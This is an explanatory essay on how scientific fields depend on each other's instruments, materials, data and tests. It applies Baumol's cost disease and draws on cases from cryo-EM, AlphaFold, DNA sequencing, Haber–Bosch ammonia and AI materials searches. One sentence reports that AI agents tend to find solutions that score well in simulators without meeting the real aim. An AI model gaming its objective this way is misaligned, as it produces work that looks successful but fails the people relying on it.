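# Dependencies between scientific fields and whether lagging fields limit overall progress

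## What it means for one field of science to depend on another

Scientific fields use one another's products. Biologists study cells through instruments that physicists and engineers designed, chemists start from materials that other people mined and purified, and physicians judge new drugs with methods from statistics. A field that supplies something another field needs for its research is upstream, and the field that uses it is downstream. A field can be upstream of one field and downstream of another, and two fields can supply each other.

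Drug development involves a chain of such dependencies. Suppose a biologist proposes that a certain protein drives a disease and that a drug might block it. To design a molecule that fits the protein, chemists want its three-dimensional structure. One way to get the structure is to freeze copies of the protein in a thin film of ice and photograph them with an electron microscope. The microscope needs a detector that can register electrons before the beam destroys the sample, and building one takes semiconductor engineering. Once the chemists have their molecule, physicians must give it to volunteers in a clinical trial, a controlled comparison that shows whether the drug works in people. A better detector does not help a company recruit patients for that trial.

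AI has made these links pressing in 2026 because it has sped up some fields far more than others. A mathematician working with the AI model Claude proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers open since 1859, and in November the Lean and Mathlib communities certified a computer-checked proof (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Laboratory work has changed much less. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that researchers use AI a great deal but get less help from it with experiments.

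### Five things a field can supply

A lagging field is one whose output grows more slowly than that of the fields that depend on it. Its effect on those fields depends partly on what it supplies and on whether they need it once or for every experiment.

Instruments are the most visible thing one field supplies to another. Meyer and Schroeder (2009), in *Untangling the Web of e-Research*, even argue that research technologies drove science rather than the reverse, and that the instruments of the 1600s caused the rapid growth of knowledge. A field that depends on an instrument needs its design only once, but it needs time on a working machine for every measurement, and that time is limited. DeBardeleben (2026), writing from Los Alamos National Laboratory in *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*, observes that accelerators have finite beam time and telescopes have limited observing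 schedules, no matter how abundant reasoning becomes.

Each experiment consumes a fresh supply of materials and reagents (substances that a reaction or test uses up), even though the recipes for making them can be shared freely. Some of the raw ingredients are scarce in nature. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of rare earth elements such as neodymium and dysprosium, which are used in high-performance magnets and come through a highly concentrated supply chain.

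Data are different because anyone can copy and reuse a dataset. A downstream field needs a given dataset to be collected only once, but someone has to collect more data when researchers ask a question it cannot answer. Hospital records, for instance, show what happened to patients under past treatment. Tomašev and colleagues point out that these records establish correlations, but that without further assumptions, researchers cannot use them to reliably predict how patients would fare under a new treatment.

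A theory or method comes closest to something one field can supply to another just once. Chemists who compute the properties of a material often use density functional theory, an approximation from quantum physics that they don't have to derive again for each calculation. Astronomers who detected gravitational waves relied on signal shapes that other physicists had calculated from Einstein's equations. New users must still learn the method, and each calculation takes computer time, but the method would still work if research in the upstream field stopped.

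The last thing one field can supply to another is a way to test results, and each new claim needs a new test. A trial of one drug does not show that the next drug works. How much this matters varies enormously between fields. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, contrasts mathematics, where a computer can verify a candidate solution at negligible cost and often at once, with biomedicine, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. The November 2026 proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis ran to about 17 million lines of code. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, records four machine checks of the proof, including one by a second, independently written checking program. All four had finished a day after the proof came out. A clinical trial, by contrast, needs human volunteers, and more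 computing power does not increase their number.

Most projects draw on several of these supplies together. DeBardeleben imagines a search for a material that can survive an extreme environment. AI agents generate ten thousand candidate compositions, simulations cut them to forty, the program picks six to synthesise, and only two fit the instrument schedule. If the agents had generated twenty thousand candidates, the two materials measured might have been better, but the schedule would still have had room for only two.

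### Complements and substitutes

In that example, instrument time is the bottleneck, or weak link, meaning the scarce input that limits output while the other inputs are plentiful. A bottleneck can only arise among complements, which are inputs where more of one cannot make up for a shortage of another. The economics blog Conversable Economist (2026) gives the example of a car in which some parts could probably withstand 300 miles an hour, but the car can go only as fast as its weakest parts allow.

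Inputs are substitutes when more of one can make up for less of another. People who argue about AI and slow laboratories perhaps disagree mainly about whether reasoning and experiment are complements or substitutes. Simulation makes them closer to substitutes, since a researcher who can rule out most candidates on a computer needs fewer experiments. Tomašev and colleagues accept simulations as filters but not as like-for-like replacements for experiments, because simulations are often crude approximations and AI agents are good at finding solutions that score well in the simulator without meeting the real aim. DeBardeleben considers the objection that capable agents should make checking easier too, since checking is partly reasoning. He answers that they will, but only until a conclusion depends on a measurement that nobody has made.

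Whether one input can substitute for another can change over time. Biologists once had no general alternative to measuring a protein's structure. AlphaFold, a program from Google DeepMind, now predicts many structures well enough that drug designers can skip the measurement for some targets. It was trained on structures that scientists had already measured, so existing data now replaces some new measurements.

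Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input can replace another. It is 0 when one input cannot replace the other, below 1 when the two are complements, and above 1 when they are substitutes.

### Baumol's slow sector

The standard account of how slow activities weigh on a growing whole comes from the economist William Baumol, and it began with music. In a 1966 book on the performing arts, in a passage that New Music USA's *New Music Economics (Part 2)* quotes, Baumol and William Bowen noted that a live performance of a 45-minute Schubert quartet takes about three hours of labour: four players for three quarters of an hour each. Manufacturers had cut the labour in a car many times over, and nobody had cut the labour in the quartet. A year later Baumol (1967), in *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth*, built a general model on the same observation. (The musical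 example in the 1967 paper is actually a half-hour horn quintet. The string quartet is the one that became famous.)

The model has two sectors and counts only labour as a cost. In the slow sector, output per hour never changes, so output is Y₁ = aL₁, where L₁ is the labour employed there and a is a constant. In the fast sector, output per hour grows at a steady rate r, so output is Y₂ = bL₂e^(rt), where t is time. Wages rise in step with productivity in the fast sector, and they are the same in both sectors because workers can move between them. Chicago Booth's *Diagnosing William Baumol's Cost Disease* gives the example of a quartet that pays Beethoven-era wages and will lose its cellist to a better-paying job.

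If the hourly wage is We^(rt), one unit of the fast sector's product costs We^(rt) / (be^(rt)) = W/b, which never changes. One unit of the slow sector's product costs We^(rt) / a, which rises without limit. If wages and fast-sector productivity both grow at 2 percent a year, a manufactured good costs the same as before, while a concert costs 2 percent more each year and about twice as much after 35 years. The concert costs more because the factory became more productive, even though the musicians play as well as they did before.

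What happens next depends on how readily buyers substitute one product for the other. If they cut back on the slow product in proportion as its relative price rises, the split of spending between the sectors stays constant and output of the slow product shrinks relative to that of the fast one. Baumol gives hand-made glassware and stately houses as examples. But if buyers treat the products as complements and insist on fixed proportions, as Baumol thought they roughly did with education, workers must keep moving into the slow sector, and its share of total cost approaches 100 percent. The growth rate of the economy is then r / (1 + Ke^(rt)), where K is the initial ratio of slow-sector to fast-sector workers. If the sectors start with equal numbers of workers and r is 2 percent, the economy initially grows at 1 percent a year. After a century, 88 percent of workers are in the slow sector and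 growth is below a quarter of a percent.

Economists call this pattern Baumol's cost disease, and its prediction about prices has held up. In *Baumol's Diseases*, Nordhaus found that relative prices clearly rose in stagnant US industries between 1948 and 2001. Baumol warned against drawing the line between sectors too sharply, noting that the mass media, where productivity had risen spectacularly, had created close substitutes for live performance.

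### When the product is knowledge

That remark about the mass media matters for science because knowledge, like a recording, can be reused. A concert has to be performed again for each new audience, while a recording can serve any number of them. Once a laboratory publishes a protein structure, every other laboratory can use it without wearing it out.

So a slow upstream field that supplies theory, method or reusable data largely escapes Baumol's mechanism, because it does not have to do twice the work when the number of downstream projects doubles. Downstream projects may have to wait for a missing theory, but once it arrives, they can all use it. The mechanism still applies to machine time, reagents and tests, which must be supplied again for each project. For example, anyone can copy the report of a clinical trial, but the next drug needs another trial, with its own patients and with nurses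 whose wages rise with everyone else's.

Research fields also differ from Baumol's sectors in that one field may need another's output. In the 1967 model, both sectors sell to the public and neither uses the other's product. Musicians can draw workers away from a car factory but cannot stop it, whereas a slow detector laboratory can stop a structural biologist's work outright. A slow field can also benefit from these links, because progress in one field may raise the productivity of research in another, an effect economists call a spillover. Baumol held that an activity is slow because of its technological structure, not an accident of its history. That is hard to dispute for string quartets but is a riskier assumption in science. Reading a human genome was once hugely expensive laboratory work, and Tomašev and colleagues note that its cost has since fallen by several orders of magnitude.

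Academic fields seldom sell their results to each other, so a shortage may never show up as a higher price. It may instead lead to a longer queue for a microscope, or to experiments taking up a growing share of the grant budget.

### Cap, delay and drag

The claim that a slow field "holds back" science can mean any of three things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the others.

A cap is a level that output cannot exceed while the slow input does not improve. Baumol's economy with fixed proportions has one. In the example that starts with equal numbers of workers, total output never reaches twice its initial level, however much the factories improve. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) makes a milder claim about research. It assumes that about 90 percent of scientific labour is routine work that AI can accelerate and 10 percent is insight that has to come one step after another.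 Even if the routine part took no time, the insight would take as long as before, so research could go at most ten times faster, and a century of work would still take ten years. If AI made the routine part only ten times faster, that work would take nineteen years. This cap applies to the pace of discovery, so discoveries would continue to accumulate. Nobody has measured the actual split between routine work and insight.

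A delay postpones gains without reducing their eventual size. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that AI may well accelerate economic growth, but that the large gains will not come until machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links. On this view, results could be modest for many years and very large later, so a slow decade would not refute it.

A drag slows growth without stopping it. It arises when one input improves more slowly than the others. If two inputs must be combined in fixed proportions, and work on one becomes 10 percent more productive each year while work on the other gains only 1 percent, overall growth falls towards 1 percent a year. Output can still reach any level given enough time.

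The same dependency can delay a single project and limit the output of a whole field. A five-year trial delays one drug by five years. If hospitals can run only a fixed number of trials a year and AI doubles the number of drugs worth testing, trial capacity limits how many drugs are tested each year, and the rest have to wait.

Estimates for biomedicine mix all of these together. Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025), in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, divided a research project into nine tasks, of which only one, carrying out the experiment, is physical. From a review of published cases, they judged that future AI could speed up cognitive tasks by as much as 100 times and physical ones by as much as 25. On those figures, the physical stage would slow research but not stop it from accelerating. The eight senior researchers they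 consulted doubted that experiments would speed up nearly that much, and the paper lists biological time constraints that no machine can shorten. If a cell culture takes a week to grow, for example, a laboratory that can grow a thousand side by side waits a week for each answer, but the wait does little to limit how many answers it gets in a year. If each experiment depends on the result of the one before, the laboratory can complete only fifty-two steps a year, however fast the reasoning between them.

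## How biology depends on instruments

Neighbouring atoms in a protein are more than a thousand times too close together for an ordinary light microscope to distinguish. Biologists therefore learned the shapes of proteins with X-rays and electron beams, whose sources and detectors came largely from physics. They have deposited the results in a public archive since 1971, so anyone can measure how output changed as new instruments arrived.

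### Crystals and synchrotrons

X-ray crystallography is the oldest method for finding the positions of a protein's atoms. A biologist purifies the protein, gets a huge number of copies to line up in a crystal, and passes X-rays through it. The crystal scatters the rays into a pattern of spots. The brightness of a spot gives the strength of a scattered wave but not its phase, meaning where its peaks fall, and computing the atoms' positions requires both. For decades crystallographers recovered the phases by soaking crystals in heavy metals and measuring again. Berman and Burley (2025), in *Protein Data Bank (PDB)*, describe how crystallographers then fitted the atoms by hand, using wire models at a scale of five centimetres to the ångström (a tenth of a nanometre). The work was slow, and RCSB PDB's *PDB Statistics*, from the archive's US data centre, lists 13 protein structures in 1976 and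 68 in 1981.

Particle physics provided a better source of X-rays. When magnets bend a beam of fast electrons around a ring, called a synchrotron, the electrons give off intense X-rays. Physicists who built these rings to study particles saw the radiation as lost energy. Hodgson (2026), in *Synchrotron structural biology at SSRL, the beginning and beyond*, looks back on the Stanford group that first showed its benefits for studying protein crystals, in a 1976 paper. The idea soon spread to England, where the chemist Dorothy Hodgkin showed a preprint to a doctoral student at Oxford in 1975. By the next year, according to *50th anniversary of the Stanford SSRL synchrotron radiation and protein crystallography initiative*, the student was running an experiment on a synchrotron at Daresbury.

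Synchrotron X-rays are bright enough for small crystals, and their tunable wavelength gave crystallographers a new way to recover the phases. Helliwell and Mitchell (2015) report in *Synchrotron radiation macromolecular crystallography* that about 90 percent of crystal structures came from synchrotrons by 2015. Genetic engineers also modified bacteria to make proteins in bulk, and robots took over setting up crystals. Berman and Burley write that solving the structure of a smaller protein once took years and now takes days to weeks.

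Biologists have crystallised only a tiny minority of proteins, according to *Physics inside* (Billinge, 2016). For the rest, crystallisation remained the bottleneck however bright the X-rays became.

### Better detectors for electron microscopes

Cryo-electron microscopy (cryo-EM) is a way to photograph frozen proteins with an electron microscope without first crystallizing them. Electrons damage the proteins, so microscopists use as few as they can. This makes the images faint and noisy, so a computer aligns and averages tens or hundreds of thousands of them. The proteins also move slightly under the beam, which blurs each image.

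For a long time, cameras held back cryo-electron microscopy. Photographic film was slow and cumbersome. Electronic cameras first had to convert electrons into visible light, which lost resolution and sensitivity, according to *Cryo electron microscopy to determine the structure of macromolecular complexes*. *New tools for automated high-resolution cryo-EM structure determination in RELION-3* reports that before 2010, microscopists had achieved resolutions better than 4 ångströms only for large, highly symmetrical viruses. Crystallographers called the field "blobology", and in *Blob-ology and biology of cryo-EM*, the microscopist Helen Saibil recalls one asking whether an image on her screen had gone out of focus.

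The direct electron detector removed the conversion step by registering electrons directly in a thin layer of silicon. The chip reads out so fast that the microscope records a film instead of a single exposure, and software shifts the frames to cancel the movement before adding them together. According to *Lab technology brings Nobel-winning cryo-EM into sharper focus* (Yang, 2017), Peter Denes of Berkeley Lab developed one of the main designs for materials scientists, who needed a fast detector to watch atoms move and defects spread. The company Gatan later sold a version to biology laboratories. Billinge traces the underlying research further back, to detectors for high-energy and space physics.

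Microscopists received prototypes of the new camera in 2012. In *Ribosome structures to near-atomic resolution from thirty thousand cryo-EM particles*, Bai, Fernandez and colleagues (2013) combined the camera with a statistical method for processing its films. They resolved the ribosome, the machine that builds proteins in cells, in unprecedented detail, using almost a hundred times fewer particle images than before. Correcting the movement required both the camera and the software. In 2024 the archive released 5,793 new structures from electron microscopy, compared with 9,241 from crystallography.

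In the terms of the previous section, this was a delay. Biologists had deposited a first structure from electron microscopy in the 1990s, but most of the gains came only with a new camera some twenty years later. It is harder to say how much biologists could have sped up the camera's development. Denes was working on someone else's problem, but Richard Henderson, who shared the 2017 Nobel Prize for cryo-EM, co-wrote one of the detector comparisons that Billinge recommends, so structural biologists were also pursuing the technology for their own purposes.

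### The Protein Data Bank and AlphaFold

The Protein Data Bank archive reached 10,000 structures in 1999 and 100,000 in 2014. wwPDB (2026), the international partnership that runs it, counted 250,441 in March 2026. Berman and Burley put the cost of replacing the 214,070 structures held in 2023 at about $21 billion, or roughly $98,000 each. Multiplying that average by the March 2026 count gives a rough estimate of nearly $25 billion. Keeping the data costs far less. In 2023, the US centre spent about $420 to check and archive each new structure and about $10 a year to preserve each old one.

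AlphaFold learned from this collection. Its second version, which won the CASP prediction contest in 2020, takes as input a protein's sequence of amino acids (its building blocks) and the sequences of related proteins from other species. Positions in the chain that tend to change together over evolution often touch in the folded protein, and the program learned to predict three-dimensional shapes from such patterns. It depended on both half a century of structural measurements and a large supply of sequencing data.

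Biologists can now skip some measurements, mostly those of the general shape of a single protein. Experiments have covered about 4 percent of the proteins of thale cress, the standard laboratory plant, while predictions cover all of them. AlphaFold also made some measurements within crystallography experiments unnecessary. Crystallographers can recover missing phases from a similar known structure, and can now use a prediction instead. *AlphaFold two years on* describes cases where this worked after every model from the archive had failed.

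Biologists still need experiments to determine protein structures precisely. In *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses*, Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023) compared AlphaFold's predictions with experimental maps and found that even very confident predictions sometimes had distorted overall shapes or misplaced side chains. Binding, which matters to drug designers, is harder to predict. A later version, AlphaFold 3, predicts how proteins hold small molecules, but Berman and Burley still regard experimental structures as more accurate and often more informative about binding. They also say that no program predicts large assemblies as accurately as experiments do, even lower-resolution ones. A single predicted shape does not show how a protein moves, which biologists can measure by nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR). They also need experiments on cells to learn when a cell makes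 the protein, which molecules it interacts with there, and what happens when it is missing.

Annual deposits in the Protein Data Bank rose from 17,063 in 2023, itself a record, to more than 20,000 in 2025. This rules out the collapse in demand for experiments after 2020 that would be expected if prediction simply replaced measurement. In a statement in CSA Trust's *Milestone* (2026), the wwPDB credits AI modelling along with cryo-EM and faster crystallography. How much AI contributed is unclear. Releases of crystal structures stayed near 10,000 a year from 2019 to 2024 while cryo-EM grew quickly, so better microscopes may explain most of the increase.

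Prediction has also changed which experiments are useful. RCSB PDB reports that the CASP contest now focuses on problems where deep learning is not yet adequate, and that its organisers find it harder to get good test cases. The test cases have to be newly measured structures that no program has had access to.

### Cheap DNA sequencing

The sequences that AlphaFold compares come mostly from reading DNA, and the cost of sequencing DNA fell faster than almost any other cost in science. According to the US National Human Genome Research Institute, sequencing a human-sized genome cost its centres about $95 million in September 2001, $7 million in October 2007, $10,000 in the middle of 2011 and $525 in May 2022. The cost fell by a factor of about 180,000 over that period. If it had halved every two years, the pace commonly associated with computer chips, it would have fallen by a factor of only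 about 1,300.

The steepest fall in sequencing costs began around 2008, when the sequencing centres changed methods. The older machines used Frederick Sanger's chemistry and sorted DNA fragments by length in thin tubes, typically 96 at a time. The newer ones fix millions of fragments to a glass surface and process them together, adding one fluorescent DNA letter to each, photographing the surface, and repeating. These machines need lasers, sensitive cameras, engineered enzymes and specially modified DNA letters, and they produce short pieces of sequence that a computer has to put in order. For human DNA, the computer matches the pieces to the reference sequence from the Human Genome Project, which took more than a decade and cost billions of dollars.

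Cheap sequencing let biologists study questions that had been too expensive to pursue. Geneticists sequenced Neanderthal DNA from old bones. Cancer researchers found the mutations in tumours by comparing them with healthy tissue from the same patients, and doctors began to diagnose rare diseases in children by sequencing their genomes. During the COVID-19 pandemic, laboratories tracked new variants of the virus almost as they appeared.

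Cheaper sequencing did much less to explain what the sequence does. A nerve cell and a liver cell in the same person carry practically the same genome, so the genome alone cannot explain why they behave differently. A doctor may find a rare variant in a patient and not know whether it causes the disease. The institute's cost figures also exclude much of the work of interpretation. As the price of sequencing fell, interpretation took up a larger share of the cost of a typical project, much as Baumol's slow sector takes up a larger share of an economy's costs.

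### How instruments move between fields

In *Scientific instrumentation and university research* (1992), the economist Nathan Rosenberg treats instruments as the capital goods of research, comparable to the machine tools in a factory. A physicist builds an apparatus to answer a question in physics. Others make it easier to use, and chemists, biologists and eventually doctors adopt it for purposes the inventor never considered. For example, Felix Bloch and Edward Purcell developed nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) in 1946 to study the magnetism of atomic nuclei. Chemists took it up to identify molecules, structural biologists have determined more than 14,000 structures with it, and hospitals use the same principle in MRI scanners.

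In a later chapter, Rosenberg (2009) distinguishes three routes by which instruments spread: from one discipline to another, from university laboratories to industry, and from industry back to researchers at large. The electron detector spread by all three. Instruments can also return to the field they came from. Billinge points out, for example, that physicists now use cryo-EM methods to study inorganic nanoparticles.

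On Rosenberg's account, the instruments biologists need most may come from people who have never thought about biology. If so, extra money for biology would do little to speed up the development of the next instrument, and a slowdown in experimental physics could hurt biology years later without anyone noticing the connection.

To count how often discoveries depend on tools, the philosopher of science Alexander Krauss examined 761 major discoveries in *Redefining the scientific method* (2024). They are all 533 that won a science Nobel Prize from 1901 to 2022 and 228 others from seven books that rank great scientists and their discoveries. Every Nobel-winning discovery used what Krauss calls a sophisticated method or instrument. This result comes close to being true by definition, because the category includes statistics and mathematics, and it is hard to imagine a modern discovery in physics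 or economics that uses neither.

*Discovery tools* (Krauss, 2026) reports that 149 of the 533 Nobel discoveries were themselves new methods or tools. It then describes ten tools that led to many later prizes, including X-ray diffraction, the electron microscope and PCR, a way of copying DNA. It classifies five of the ten as coming from physics, four from chemistry and one from statistics and genetics. Biologists or medical researchers use all ten. This fits well with Rosenberg's account of the direction in which instruments move between fields.

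Most of the ten inventors had run into the limits of an existing tool and set out to overcome them, which fits less well with the idea that useful instruments are by-products of work on something else. Arne Tiselius, for instance, developed electrophoresis, which separates molecules with an electric field, because the ultracentrifuge could not separate proteins well enough. Charles Townes, whose maser led to the laser, had no particular application in mind. Most of the first versions cost less than $1,000 in 2025 prices. But direct electron detectors needed a semiconductor industry, so the low cost of first versions in the 1930s may be a poor guide to what the next instrument will cost.

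Both studies sample only successes, discoveries that won Nobel Prizes or appeared in popular rankings, often decades later. They leave out expensive instruments that produced no major discovery, so they can show that great discoveries used new tools, but not how likely a new tool is to produce one. Krauss also used some judgement in compiling the list of ten, including PCR as a more recent example when the particle detector was a borderline candidate. *Predictable serendipity*, a related analysis, is more informative about timing. It found that about one in six major discoveries came with a report of a lucky accident, and that these accidents tended to happen soon after a new tool made the observation possible.

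### Measuring a living cell

Biologists still lack a tool that can follow a whole cell at work. Plesa (2026), in *AI for Bio Doesn't Need More Data*, argues that every measurement in molecular biology involves a trade-off between three qualities: being fast enough to follow the cell, leaving the cell alive, and covering thousands of variables at once. Existing tools achieve at most two.

| Method | Speed | Does the cell survive? | Breadth |
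|---|---|---|---|
| Fluorescent tags under a microscope | Real time | Yes | Three or four proteins |
| RNA sequencing | One reading, with results after several days | No | Thousands of genes |
| Voltage clamp on a nerve cell | Faster than the membrane changes | Yes | One variable |

RNA sequencing reads the messages that a cell copies from its genes. These messages indicate which proteins the cell can make, but they change over hours, while a white blood cell chasing a bacterium reacts within seconds. Researchers can kill a fresh batch of cells at each time point and put the results in order, but each batch contains different cells, and the average may not match how any single cell changed.

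The voltage clamp is Plesa's example of what a better instrument could do. It continuously measures the voltage across a nerve cell's membrane and feeds in enough current to hold it at a chosen value. Researchers can infer from the current how many channels in the membrane are open. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley used such measurements to work out equations in 1952 that still predict nerve impulses. Plesa wants the same kind of feedback control for many variables at once, and says that the most important experiments cannot be run at any budget until someone builds the instrument. On this view, the lack of instruments limits progress in biology, and faster reasoning will not remove that limit.

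The opposing view is that the data already contain the information and better models will extract it. AlphaFold is the best evidence for this. Protein sequences had always contained traces of three-dimensional structure, but it took a better model to infer structure from them reliably. Cells can be studied in a similar way, to a degree. A dead cell contains both newly made and processed RNA, and comparing the two suggests which genes were becoming more or less active when it died.

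No model can recover how fast a gene switches on and off from a single snapshot of a settled population, however many cells the snapshot includes. Suppose the gene switches on at rate *a* and off at rate *b*. Once the population settles, the fraction of cells with the gene on is *a*/(*a* + *b*), which stays the same if both rates are multiplied by a thousand. A gene that switches about once a second therefore gives the same fraction as one that switches about every quarter of an hour. Researchers can find the switching speed for the population by disturbing the cells and killing batches at intervals to measure them, because the fraction returns to its settled value at rate *a* + *b*. If individual cells differ, this still does not show which ones switch quickly or what a particular cell will do next.

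Models trained on dead cells have so far had mixed results even on questions that suit them. Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested several models that predict how a cell's gene activity changes after researchers alter one or two genes. None did better than deliberately simple methods. Newer models may improve on that, and the problem could be the models rather than the data. Some useful data also exist but are unpublished. Berman and Burley estimate that drug companies hold a hundred thousand or more such structures of proteins bound to small molecules, which could improve predictions of binding without new experiments.

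Plesa's case is therefore strong for the behaviour of individual cells and weaker for structure, where a model could learn from the record evolution left. Plesa may also want to measure more variables than control requires. Hodgkin and Huxley succeeded with one variable, and an automated insulin pump regulates blood sugar by measuring little besides glucose. Nobody knows how many variables a biologist would have to track to control an ageing or cancerous cell. The missing instrument is much closer if a few dozen are enough than if thousands are needed.

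Some laboratories are trying to combine instruments instead of waiting for one that does everything. Biohub, a research organisation, plans light and electron microscopes designed to work together. A light microscope can film a few labelled proteins in a living cell, and an electron microscope can then show the surrounding structures in far more detail. The cell has to be dead before it goes into the electron microscope, so the detailed image shows only one moment.

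## How chemistry depends on materials and on the ability to make them

Chemists depend both on knowing which material would work and on someone being able to make it. Those who read about a better catalyst, a substance that speeds up a reaction without being used up, still have to obtain it, whereas biologists can use a protein structure as soon as someone publishes it.

Many of the materials chemists need are solids that must survive the reaction. Manufacturers produce chlorine, for instance, by passing an electric current through brine. Their graphite electrodes used to wear away, and in the 1960s they began replacing them with titanium coated with ruthenium oxide. Polymer membranes that let sodium ions through but hold back chloride later allowed many plants to stop using mercury. Reactors for hot, corrosive or high-pressure gases need special alloys. Analytical chemists rely on new materials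 too. The strongest magnets in NMR spectrometers need superconducting wire, mostly based on niobium. Many infrared spectrometers detect light with mercury cadmium telluride, a semiconductor that military laboratories developed for thermal imaging.

### Ammonia, 1909 to 1913

Ammonia is the starting point for most nitrogen fertiliser. Chemists make it from nitrogen and hydrogen by the reaction N₂ + 3H₂ ⇌ 2NH₃. The reaction gives off heat, so most of the ammonia breaks down again at high temperatures. At low temperatures the gases hardly react, but a catalyst makes the reaction fast enough at a temperature where a useful amount of ammonia remains. High pressure increases the yield because the reaction turns four molecules of gas into two.

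In July 1909 Fritz Haber and his assistant Robert Le Rossignol showed visitors from the German company BASF a bench apparatus that made about 80 grams of ammonia an hour. It ran at nearly 200 atmospheres and more than 500°C, with osmium as the catalyst. Osmium is one of the rarest metals on Earth. BASF bought most of the world's stock, roughly 100 kilograms, which was far too little for industrial production.

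Alwin Mittasch led BASF's search for a cheaper catalyst for making ammonia. His group built small test reactors with interchangeable cartridges and ran them day and night. Pure iron had performed poorly, but in November 1909 a sample of Swedish iron ore worked surprisingly well. Its impurities were responsible, so the group began deliberately adding small amounts of other substances to iron. By early 1912 it had tested about 2,500 mixtures in some 6,500 runs. Most ammonia plants still use something close to the mixture the group chose, iron with a little aluminium oxide and potassium oxide. Industry used the iron catalyst for decades before chemists worked out in detail how it works.

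Carl Bosch, who ran the project, also needed a reactor that would last. His first steel tubes burst after about 80 hours. Hot hydrogen under pressure seeps into steel and combines with the carbon that makes it strong, which leaves the metal brittle. Iron with almost no carbon resists this damage but is too weak to contain the pressure. In 1911 Bosch combined the two metals, using a soft iron liner to face the gas and a steel shell around it to carry the load. Small holes in the shell let out any hydrogen that got through the liner before it could damage the steel. BASF opened its plant at Oppau in September 1913, with a planned output of about 30 tonnes of ammonia a day, roughly fifteen thousand times that of Haber's laboratory apparatus.

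The missing materials therefore delayed industrial ammonia by about four years. Catalyst and reactor were complements, since even the best catalyst is useless in a tube that bursts. But a more active catalyst could substitute to a small extent for a stronger reactor, because it works at a lower temperature, where less pressure is enough. Four years is probably short for such a delay, because BASF knew exactly what it lacked, had the money to look for a catalyst and a reactor at the same time, and employed the people who found them.

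### Predicting a crystal

Mittasch's group had to make each mixture before it could learn anything about it. Researchers can now calculate whether a crystal should be stable before anyone has made it. A crystal counts as stable in these calculations if no combination of other compounds with the same overall composition has lower energy. The lowest-energy compounds form the convex hull, and a crystal above the hull would tend to break up into compounds on it.

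*Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023) describes Google DeepMind's GNoME, the best-known search of this kind. The team generated more than a billion candidates, mostly by swapping elements in known crystals, and used a neural network to estimate the energy of each. They checked the promising ones with density functional theory, which is slower, and used the results to train the network for the next round. After six rounds, more than 80 percent of the structures the network selected passed this check, compared with fewer than 6 percent at the start.

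The search found 2.2 million structures that were stable relative to the compounds already in the databases. Only 381,000 of them were still stable when also compared with one another. Other researchers had independently made 736 of GNoME's structures. Chemists have never tried to make most of the rest, so 736 out of 381,000 is not a success rate, though it is sometimes treated as one.

Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery*, checked samples of the predictions and found "scant evidence" of compounds that were new, believable and useful. About 11 percent of the entries in the stable set contain highly radioactive elements such as actinium and plutonium, which makes most of them impractical. Cheetham and Seshadri also picked ten entries at random and matched the structure of every one to a known compound.

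Their main objection was about disorder. When two elements are chemically alike, their atoms tend to share the same positions in a crystal at random, as sodium and potassium do in a mixed salt. Heat favours this mixing, and chemists make most inorganic solids at high temperatures. But the calculations assume a temperature of absolute zero and a small repeating unit, so they give each element its own positions. One entry, for example, puts terbium and samarium in separate positions, although their ions have the same charge and almost the same size. So a single disordered compound that chemists have known for years can appear in a database as several new ordered ones.

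Merchant and colleagues had warned that later discoveries could push their crystals off the hull, just as GNoME had displaced at least 5,000 earlier entries. Their co-author Muratahan Aykol continued to present the catalogue as useful. In slides for the semiconductor industry, Aykol (2024) pointed to new chlorides that another group had made using GNoME's predicted stabilities. Both sides may be right, since a list can guide a chemist who knows a family of compounds well and still be a poor count of new materials.

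Further calculation can rule out some weak candidates with little effort. *Predicting Novel Stable Materials for Experimental Synthesis* (2026) re-examined 894 materials that an earlier project had reported as stable, compared them with a larger set of competing materials, and proposed 25 as high-confidence targets for the laboratory.

### Choosing ingredients and making the powder

Predicting a material's structure does not tell chemists how to make it. To make an oxide or a phosphate, they usually grind several powders together and heat them for hours. The choice of starting powders, or precursors, matters as much as the elements in them, because the powders react in steps. If an early step forms a very stable by-product, little energy is left to drive the reaction to the target material.

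A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, tried to automate this work. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes its attempt to make 58 targets that calculations placed on or very near the hull. Models trained on published syntheses proposed up to five recipes for each target. Robots weighed and mixed the powders, heated them in one of four furnaces, and measured the product with X-rays. If the target made up less than half of the product, another program chose new precursors. The team reported making 41 new compounds in 17 days. They later revised this to 36 compounds from 57 targets.

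Only 30 percent of the 353 recipes produced their target, even though the laboratory eventually made most of the targets. The route matters because it affects how much energy is available to drive the last step. For a compound of calcium, iron, phosphorus and oxygen, the first route formed two stable phosphates along the way, which left 8 thousandths of an electronvolt per atom for that step. A different route left 77 thousandths, and the yield rose by about 70 percent.

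Seventeen targets did not form, eleven of them because the reactions were too slow. The team ground up some failed samples by hand and reheated them at higher temperatures, which produced two more targets. One target failed because an ingredient evaporated and another because the product turned to glass. For three others, the calculated stability was probably wrong, so no recipe would have helped.

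Synthesis is also far slower than prediction. At A-Lab's pace of 57 targets in 17 days, one such laboratory would need about three centuries to try all 381,000 of GNoME's stable crystals, though nobody would want to try them all.

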